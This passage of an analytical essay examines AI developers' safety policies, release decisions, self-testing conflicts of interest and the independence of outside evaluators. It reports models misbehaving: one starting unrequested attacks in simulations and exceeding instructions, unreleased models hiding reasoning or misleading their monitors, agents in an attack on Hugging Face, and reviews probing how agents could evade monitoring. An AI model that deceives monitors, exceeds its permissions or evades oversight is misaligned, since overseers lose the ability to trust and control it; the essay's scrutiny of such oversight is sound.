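Some revisions are clearly sensible, such as replacing a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing. A developer can make its motives less suspect by applying the old threshold to models it has already tested and the new one only to later models. It can also let someone else approve the change. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with a list of changes, and its board must approve each version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

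The law can make it harder for developers to break their promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less.

### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

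For its own models, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 on any that could help with biological or chemical weapons. It also promises to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding and include, for the most capable models, security strong enough to stop a top-tier state from stealing the weights.

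Anthropic says it made the change because its thresholds had turned out to be too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act, and because governments had moved slowly. It also thought it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone, citing a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

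The old promise was always weaker than it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, who point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the new version. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Anthropic is unlikely to achieve the same effect by publishing a report in which it admits to an unacceptable risk and justifies the release.

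They nevertheless came to support the change, because they thought Anthropic had only three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the footnote to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think an honest policy is better than one nobody will follow.

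This is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused, as Williams and Freund suspected. But a company's willingness to keep a promise is partly up to the company. A borrower who announces that he won't repay a loan is more honest than one who secretly plans not to, but he still owes the money. People who joined or supported Anthropic because of the old promise have a complaint similar to the lender's.

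Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. If it has a model powerful enough to transform AI research and a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. Neither commitment applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to release is strongest and when a commitment would probably be most useful.

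In that situation, Anthropic might argue that its model adds little to the risk that others already create. If this argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic has also clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This adds flexibility, but it isn't a commitment to pause that anyone could enforce.

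### Four release decisions

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with dangerous results in four quite different ways.

| Model | Result | Action | Stated reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Anthropic gave it only to selected partners | To help defenders find and fix flaws |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The underlying model could help with high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity | Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards and gave trusted partners Mythos 5 with the relevant ones lifted | To offer the model widely while blocking high-risk requests |
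| GPT-6 Astra, September | It reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | OpenAI tightened its protections and released the model with its strongest cyber functions limited | OpenAI had promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It showed unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI shelved the release | To balance the model's capability against that behaviour |

Anthropic went beyond its policy when it restricted Mythos Preview, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which had taken effect less than two months earlier, has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund note that it dropped the old policy's references to them. Advance commitments can miss the danger that turns up first, so a developer that follows its policy can't assume it has done enough.

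The release of Fable 5 depended more on testing the safeguards than on testing the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so testing that model without safeguards can't show why one is fit for the public and the other isn't. Anthropic therefore needed evidence that ordinary users could not bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that it could trust the partners who received Mythos 5.

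OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is harder to assess. Sam Altman explained the new precautions by saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this as a sign that Astra was misaligned, meaning it sometimes acted against its intended goals. Limiting the cyber functions available to customers is a sensible response to misuse, but it does much less to stop a model from starting an attack nobody asked for, as Astra did in AISI's simulations.

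OpenAI took that problem more seriously with the next version. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Withholding the model was a better response than filtering customers' requests, because a filter would have been a poor remedy for a model that exceeded its instructions.

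These decisions are evidence that companies can often bear the downsides of caution, though outsiders have to rely mostly on the companies' own explanations. Holding back may even help a company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced another pause in November. Warnings about a model can also advertise its power.

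### When keeping a model private is not enough

A dangerous model can harm outsiders before it is released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluator METR in January 2025, compares AI with ordinary products. Testing a car before it goes on sale makes sense because most of the danger begins when people drive it. With a powerful AI model, someone might steal the weights before release, or an employee might secretly use the model to do harm. The model might also pursue goals that nobody intended, by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, perhaps even during training.

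Cancelling a release does not prevent theft, because the model's weights can be stolen as long as the company keeps them. It may also leave the public less prepared. METR gives the example of an AI model that can produce convincing fake photographs of anything. People who know such a model exists can be suspicious of what they see, but if its developer keeps it secret, anyone who misuses it will fool them more easily.

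METR still wants developers to test models before release, but thinks they should start much earlier. In its view, they should at least test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely. They should also forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and avoid training one they can't handle safely. It also recommends better security and monitoring inside the company, public rules for these decisions and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

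OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the later attack on Hugging Face. A decision about its release would have come too late to help.

Axios has since reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about their companies' unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report, which cited more than two dozen sources. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Some also feared executives would put profit before safety. The companies were considering limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

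OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The anonymous sources may not be typical of the staff, but Anthropic conceded METR's main point. OpenAI's reply, at least as reported, does not address the danger of using a model internally.

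Anthropic's policy covers some of this danger. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly more risk than its public ones, it must include the model in its risk reports and publish a discussion of it within 30 days. Anthropic also describes a review before it uses a model internally. But staff could be using a dangerous model for weeks before anyone outside hears of it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts another complaint from critics, that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains no binding rules on internal use.

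On 30 November Amodei announced stricter measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that the pause will last until Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse, and that safety research is exempt from the wait. The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

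These measures come closer to what METR recommended, because they apply to training and internal use as well as release. Amodei also wants a law that would let regulators block internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the company's measures as experiments and does not promise to keep them.

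Amodei still rejects a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. Anthropic could answer part of this objection by saying now which test results would make it stop.

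## When the developer tests its own model

The results that could make a developer stop usually come from tests it runs itself. In the virology trial, Anthropic set the task, chose the passing score and interpreted the results for a model it planned to sell. AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework", as Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts it in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

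### Conflict of interest, fraud and honest error

In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Dennis Thompson (2009) describes a conflict of interest as a substantial risk that a secondary interest will have too much influence on a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, which for an evaluator is to find out how dangerous a model is. Secondary interests include money, promotion and loyalty to colleagues who want to launch on time. There is nothing wrong with having them, as long as they don't outweigh the primary interest.

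A conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has one even if he makes every decision correctly.

A tester can commit fraud by changing a failing score to a pass, or make an honest mistake by copying the wrong column, without having a conflict of interest. A conflict makes fraud more tempting, but it can also bias people who are trying to be fair. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* cites research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions, and that people may not notice the influence. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, this kind of bias can be worse than deliberate misconduct because biased researchers don't know that anything has changed.

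Thompson argues that most people affected by a professional decision can't judge it, and that even experts may not be able to until the damage is done. This would be an objection to a developer asking the public to judge its tests on their merits and ignore its finances.

Thompson thinks a conflict of interest is worse if more money is at stake, the person has more discretion, the possible harm is greater, or nobody independent reviews the decision. An executive who decides whether mixed results cross a threshold for biological weapons has far more discretion than a technician who marks multiple-choice answers against a key.

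Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, and it helps when readers could not otherwise have known about the conflict. The Transformer article, which criticises Google, ends by disclosing that its author's partner works at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's system card is different because readers already know that the company wrote it. They need to know what choices Anthropic made while producing it, and whether anyone outside the company checked those choices.

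### Where bias can enter

A 2025 critique of reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that the published results mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe enough. Many of the scores were high, and the companies rarely explained why those scores should be reassuring.

OpenAI, for example, reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but did not explain why these results put o3 below its threshold. None of the three companies said in its report what would have proved its conclusions wrong. A company that hasn't said in advance how it will interpret a borderline score can choose whichever interpretation suits its launch.

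Vague thresholds leave developers the same freedom. Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies on how well they defined the amount of risk they would accept, and all scored below 25%. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Several companies also judged their risk relative to their competitors' risk, so they could all lower their standards together.

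Bias may be hardest to see in elicitation. Meta concluded from its tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking skills. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. According to the critique, the model did lack dangerous skills, but Meta's tests had not shown it. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then revised it to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts.

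On part of RE-Bench, another test of AI research, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. The evaluator METR had already got Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.51, which exceeded Anthropic's result for the same model by ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

A developer can also choose what to leave out. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but did not say how much better. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer.

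None of this proves that the companies' interests biased their tests. The critique's author admitted to picking the worst visible examples of elicitation, and the companies were working quickly in a young field. Poor elicitation also makes a model look weaker than it is, so a careless tester with no financial interest would err in the same direction as a biased one. But this means a developer that wants to release a model can get the result it wants by putting little effort into elicitation. Its staff have a strong reason to check the test for faults when a score is alarming, but little reason to do so when it is reassuring.

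### Reporting only the tests that came out well

Selective reporting means choosing which tests or results to publish after seeing how they came out. It can mislead readers even if everything the developer publishes is true.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30%. Passing means that the test finds no dangerous capability. The developer names one test in advance, and its model passes. A safe model is three times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so the result favours "safe" by 3 to 1.

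Suppose the developer runs five independent tests of this kind and reports only a pass. A safe model has a 99.999% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.1^5), but a dangerous model has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5). The reported pass therefore favours "safe" by only about 1.2 to 1, although each test is as accurate as before.

This could easily change a decision. If a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is safe. A pass on the test named in advance raises the odds to 12 to 1, which lowers the chance of danger to about 8%. A pass picked from five tests raises them only to about 4.8 to 1, which leaves the chance of danger at about 17%. The earlier cut-off for withholding a model, about 9%, lies between these two figures, so a regulator who mistakes the picked pass for the one named in advance will approve a model that should be withheld.

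The missing results could be strong evidence that the model is safe or that it is dangerous. If the model passed all five tests, the full set of results favours "safe" by 243 to 1. If it passed one and failed four, the full set favours "dangerous" by about 800 to 1. In both cases the developer could truthfully announce that its model had passed a safety test.

These figures hold only if the tests are independent. If all five share a flaw and always agree, one pass is as informative as five, and picking it does no harm. Tests by a single company, using the same elicitation and helpful-only model, probably agree more often than independent ones would.

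A developer that wants attention can run several tests and publicise only a failure. If a dangerous model fails each test 70% of the time and a safe one 10%, failing a single test named in advance favours "dangerous" by 7 to 1. Across five independent tests, a dangerous model is almost certain to fail at least one, but a safe model also has a 41% chance of doing so, and the ratio falls to about 2.4 to 1.

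Selective reporting is a problem for version (a) of the separation claim, which says that a score's meaning does not depend on what anyone does with it. A developer that publishes some results and hides others changes what readers can learn. Limiting (a) to a particular score on a particular date dealt with the problem of leaked test questions, but it doesn't help here.

But someone at the company who sees all five results can interpret each of them as before. For that person, a pass on the third test favours "safe" by 3 to 1, whatever the press office publishes. Readers know only that the developer had a pass to publish, and how strongly that favours "safe" depends on how the developer decided what to publish. So version (a) is true of a result only when it comes with the full record of testing.

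This also hurts honest developers. A developer that ran only one test and passed it deserves the full 3 to 1, but readers who suspect four hidden failures will give it less credit. It can earn full credit by naming its tests beforehand and publishing all the results, or by letting an outsider see the ones that are too dangerous to publish. More detail about the published test wouldn't help, because readers still wouldn't know whether there were others.

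### Warnings as advertising

Developers can gain from making a model sound dangerous, because a model that frightens governments also seems powerful. Critics have accused developers of this since 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced the decision to hold back GPT-2.

Some researchers thought OpenAI was wise to withhold the full GPT-2 model, while others called the decision a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no position on the decision but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

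OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019. The harms it had feared never appeared, perhaps partly because similar models were available by then. Sam Altman has since conceded that the fears were unfounded, according to Dnes.bg's *Защо компаниите, разработващи ИИ, искат да се страхувате от тях?*, a Bulgarian version of a BBC article. OpenAI therefore misjudged the danger, but it could have done so in good faith.

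OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described a test in which the model deceived a TaskRabbit worker. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that the card did not mention the humans who had prompted the model and intervened along the way. This omission made the model seem more independent than it was. The article suggests that companies may volunteer such stories because the stories are excellent advertising.

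The charge came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the test was easier than a real attack because some protections were off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that the model was only incrementally better than earlier ones. According to Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the announcement lacked the measurements needed to verify its claims and wondered whether it was meant to attract investment.

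Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman also criticized Anthropic's message, calling it "fear-based marketing". He runs a competitor, so he has a conflict of interest too. In 2015 he himself said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI offered in 2019. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. That improvement is hard to call incremental. However, the figures are Anthropic's own, and AISI's independent test on a simulated network showed a smaller gap between the two models.

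Outside programmers had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said AI-written security reports had been mostly worthless until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". This is good evidence that AI had become a serious threat to software in general, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models.

The commercial evidence is mixed too. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting the model, which a company merely seeking publicity might not do. But it planned to charge its partners for access once their free credits ran out. Planet Earth and Beyond mentions an OpenAI memo that described Anthropic as short of computing power. If so, Anthropic might have struggled to offer the model to everyone anyway.

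Some critics think developers want political influence more than sales. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told the BBC that if companies present AI as almost supernaturally dangerous, people feel powerless and think only the companies can protect them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise argues that talk of danger helps keep regulators away. Emily Bender, quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), thinks such talk distracts from harms companies are already causing, such as environmental damage and worker exploitation.

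Anthropic's later behaviour doesn't fit the charge about regulators very well, since Amodei has asked for a law that would let regulators block companies from using dangerous models internally. An established company can still benefit from strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

A developer's commercial motive for issuing a warning is a reason to check the warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Khlaaf's complaint about missing measurements is therefore more useful than Altman's about marketing, because Anthropic can answer it with evidence. Anthropic has partly done so by publishing details of many of the flaws after their waiting periods. Marcus said he felt "played" by the announcement, but he also credited Anthropic with admirable restraint. He concludes in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that governments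 should oversee releases because outsiders can't tell real concern from advertising.

### How little outsiders can check

Companies have few internal checks on these conflicts. Of the 12 policies Stelling and colleagues scored, only Anthropic's described in detail a senior executive with specific responsibility for risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, found that even the best companies lacked independent oversight. Weak oversight makes biased results more likely to go unnoticed, but these ratings don't measure how many results are biased.

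Many developers publish no results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The count included tests for toxic language and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

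The percentage might look better under a different method. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis required a specific finding about a named model and did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested one model and released it in ten sizes would get credit for one release out of ten. For similar reasons, SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety. The news reports give no comparable figure for American developers.

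A lack of published results also doesn't show that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and red teaming, but such a general statement did not count as a result. China's registration process for AI products requires a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and found serious risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute anonymized most of the results it reported.

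If a company is known to test every model and publish every pass, a missing result probably means the model failed. Readers can infer almost nothing about a model from a missing result when its developer rarely publishes any. The public can't use unpublished results, so 31 out of 857 is a poor record even if the companies tested every model.

### The case for self-testing

Developers still have good reasons to test their own models. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the necessary expertise is in private companies. Elicitation often requires repeated adjustments to a particular model, so even the people designing a test may need extensive access to the model. Developers already have that access, which makes their tests cheaper and better informed.

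They can also start sooner. If a serious harm could be close and nobody has a good test for it, Thurnherr and colleagues think the fastest capable group should build one. That will often be the developer, which can test a model during training, before outsiders have seen it. Keeping the work inside the company also means that fewer people can leak the model or its commercial secrets. (For tests that use classified information about weapons, security is a reason to give the work to a government.)

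These arguments justify letting developers run tests, but not letting them control every step. Thurnherr and colleagues think the conflict is especially worrying when evaluations inform regulation. They want public bodies to play a larger part where preventing harm matters most and private evaluators have competing interests. For example, an outside evaluator may need more work from the company it is judging.

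Medical institutions sometimes accept a conflict of interest because they need the conflicted person's knowledge. Thompson gives the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising treatment and may have to help design its trial. An institution could let her advise on the dose and put someone else in charge. He warns that such an arrangement amounts to permitting the conflict unless independent oversight continues.

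A developer could similarly prepare the model and do most of the elicitation, while a government institute chose the pass mark and interpreted the score. In the virology trial, someone outside Anthropic would have decided whether the participants' average was reassuring. The institute would also need to repeat some of the tasks itself, in case the developer had not tried hard enough. By doing this on RE-Bench, it would have found that Sonnet 3.6 could score more than twice what Anthropic had reported.

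## Who controls what outside evaluators publish

An outside evaluator has no model to sell, so using one removes the most obvious conflict of interest in a developer's tests of its own models. But the evaluator may still depend on the developer, which may choose it, pay it, decide what it can see and approve what it publishes.

### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one of these ways but not in another. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models, and it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of a test, but it never accepts money that depends on the result, and it keeps control of its own reports.

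An outside evaluator's report can be biased even if the developer never edits it. A developer that chooses its evaluator can avoid a harsh one, and if it also pays, the evaluator has to consider how its findings will affect its chances of another contract. A developer that controls access and publication can keep the evaluator from seeing the worst evidence, or the public from learning of it.

These ties can be hard to avoid. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this as a possible conflict. A harsh report by Faculty could cost Accenture money elsewhere.

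Personal ties are common too. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its assessments have close relationships with company employees. A rule against all such ties would leave very few evaluators, because the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide and most people with the right expertise have had some contact with the companies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

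Economists have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its inspector. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, and each hired its own auditor.

The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new auditing system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other people to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

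Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but 59% did in the repeat measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

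This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change both the report and the behaviour of the company it audits. It is less clear which part of the new system caused these effects, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checking together.

Some of the new system would be hard to copy in AI. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare its reading with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model's score indicates danger. Random assignment also needs a large pool of interchangeable auditors. A specialist in virology can't take over a review of network security, so a government would have to choose at random from a separate short list of qualified groups for each kind of test.

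The payment rules would matter less for evaluators like METR that already refuse fees. The repeat measurements may be the most useful part to copy, because an evaluator has a reason to be careful, regardless of who chose it, if it knows someone else will rerun a sample of its tests.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories that broke the limits, so the factories had a reason to pollute less once the regulator was getting honest readings. An AI developer might not change anything after an honest report if nobody can make it.

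The auditors reported to the regulator, so the experiment did not test who should decide what the public sees. Most of the argument over AI evaluators has been about that question.

### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, dates the first to March 2026. In it, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get round the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

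Outside evaluators had mostly tested models through a remote connection shortly before release. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not whether the developer would notice if the model misbehaved inside the company. Remote testers also tend to get little time. For example, two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

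On-site inspection is routine in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and American bank examiners are permanently present at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Those inspectors work for the government, and a plant or bank can't send them away, whereas an embedded AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to be there.

### The promises of September and the contracts of October

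In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could remove information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or dangerous to its security, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI, and the company said within days that they should have "editorial independence".

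More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter that month setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed the White House accord. It includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't explain how the evaluation should work.

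In October, however, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Reuters had seen an existing contract that prohibited an evaluator from publishing a company's confidential information without the company's consent.

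Both companies disputed this account, at least in part. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate.

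The evidence about the negotiations is limited because it comes from unnamed people, and one of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. But Anthropic's own reply is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. An evaluator that needs the company's approval to publish a report is under its editorial control, even if the requirement is temporary. Anthropic can fairly say that newcomers are more likely to reveal a secret by accident, but it could deal with that by reading the report and removing the secret, without having the power to reject the conclusions.

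New evaluators are also the least able to resist a company's control over what they publish. A firm on its first contract has little reputation to bargain with and knows the company may not invite it back, whereas a well-known group can walk away and say why, and people will listen.

### Two reviews of OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried out two reviews at OpenAI in July and August, on very different terms. In the first, they investigated what OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. In the second, they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

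| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring review |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from each |
| Time | Six days over three visits | 21 July to 11 August |
| What the public received | A detailed report in August | A broad summary in October |
| What OpenAI could remove | Any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Sensitive information |
| What the evaluators could disclose about cuts | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions | Nothing independently |

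METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the first review. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned for two days on site, but it invited the evaluators back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out that the data were incomplete. They got a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. Without the right to report such gaps, they might have had to rely on the incomplete set.

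OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. It limited the dates and excluded its own handling of the incident and its plans for preventing another. The evaluators could describe in detail what the agents had done, but not judge how well OpenAI had responded. A developer can protect itself this way without removing anything from a report, because the evaluators never examine the subjects that might embarrass it.

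The redactions themselves seem to have done little harm. The evaluators had put more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty word for word, and they paraphrased others. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also had them remove part of a name that one agent had given itself. METR states at the top of the public report that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

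The evaluators' concern about their relationships with AI companies was less visible but may have mattered more. They wrote that METR relies on working well with these companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how much the wording changed.

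METR was unusually honest to disclose this, and its motive was partly good, since the public benefits if companies keep inviting investigators. But a restaurant inspector who worried about being invited back would face the same pressure. METR refused payment, but that couldn't remove the pressure, because OpenAI still controlled access.

The public learned much less from the monitoring review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a summary, according to CNA. They worked on computers that OpenAI supplied, could not take them off the premises, and were accompanied by company staff. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the evaluators never meant the pilot to provide full public transparency.

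OpenAI had a better reason for secrecy here. A detailed account of how agents could escape its monitoring might help an attacker, or an agent that found the report online. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its deployed safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

This is a reason to withhold the weaknesses, but not to stop the evaluators from saying that something is missing. They had been able to do so in other work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes much the same statement about redactions as the Hugging Face report. The restriction also doesn't fit the standard practice that OpenAI described to Reuters in October, although the company ran this pilot before making its September promises. METR and Redwood expect more openness.

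Readers benefit from knowing that something was cut, even if they can't learn what it was. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, 20 of which describe a serious problem, and developers remove that finding from 10 of the 20. Readers then see 90 reports that mention no serious problem, but 10 of those, about 11%, originally described one. If evaluators can flag important cuts, readers know which 10 to worry about and can trust the other 80.

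### The November agreements

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced assessments by four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

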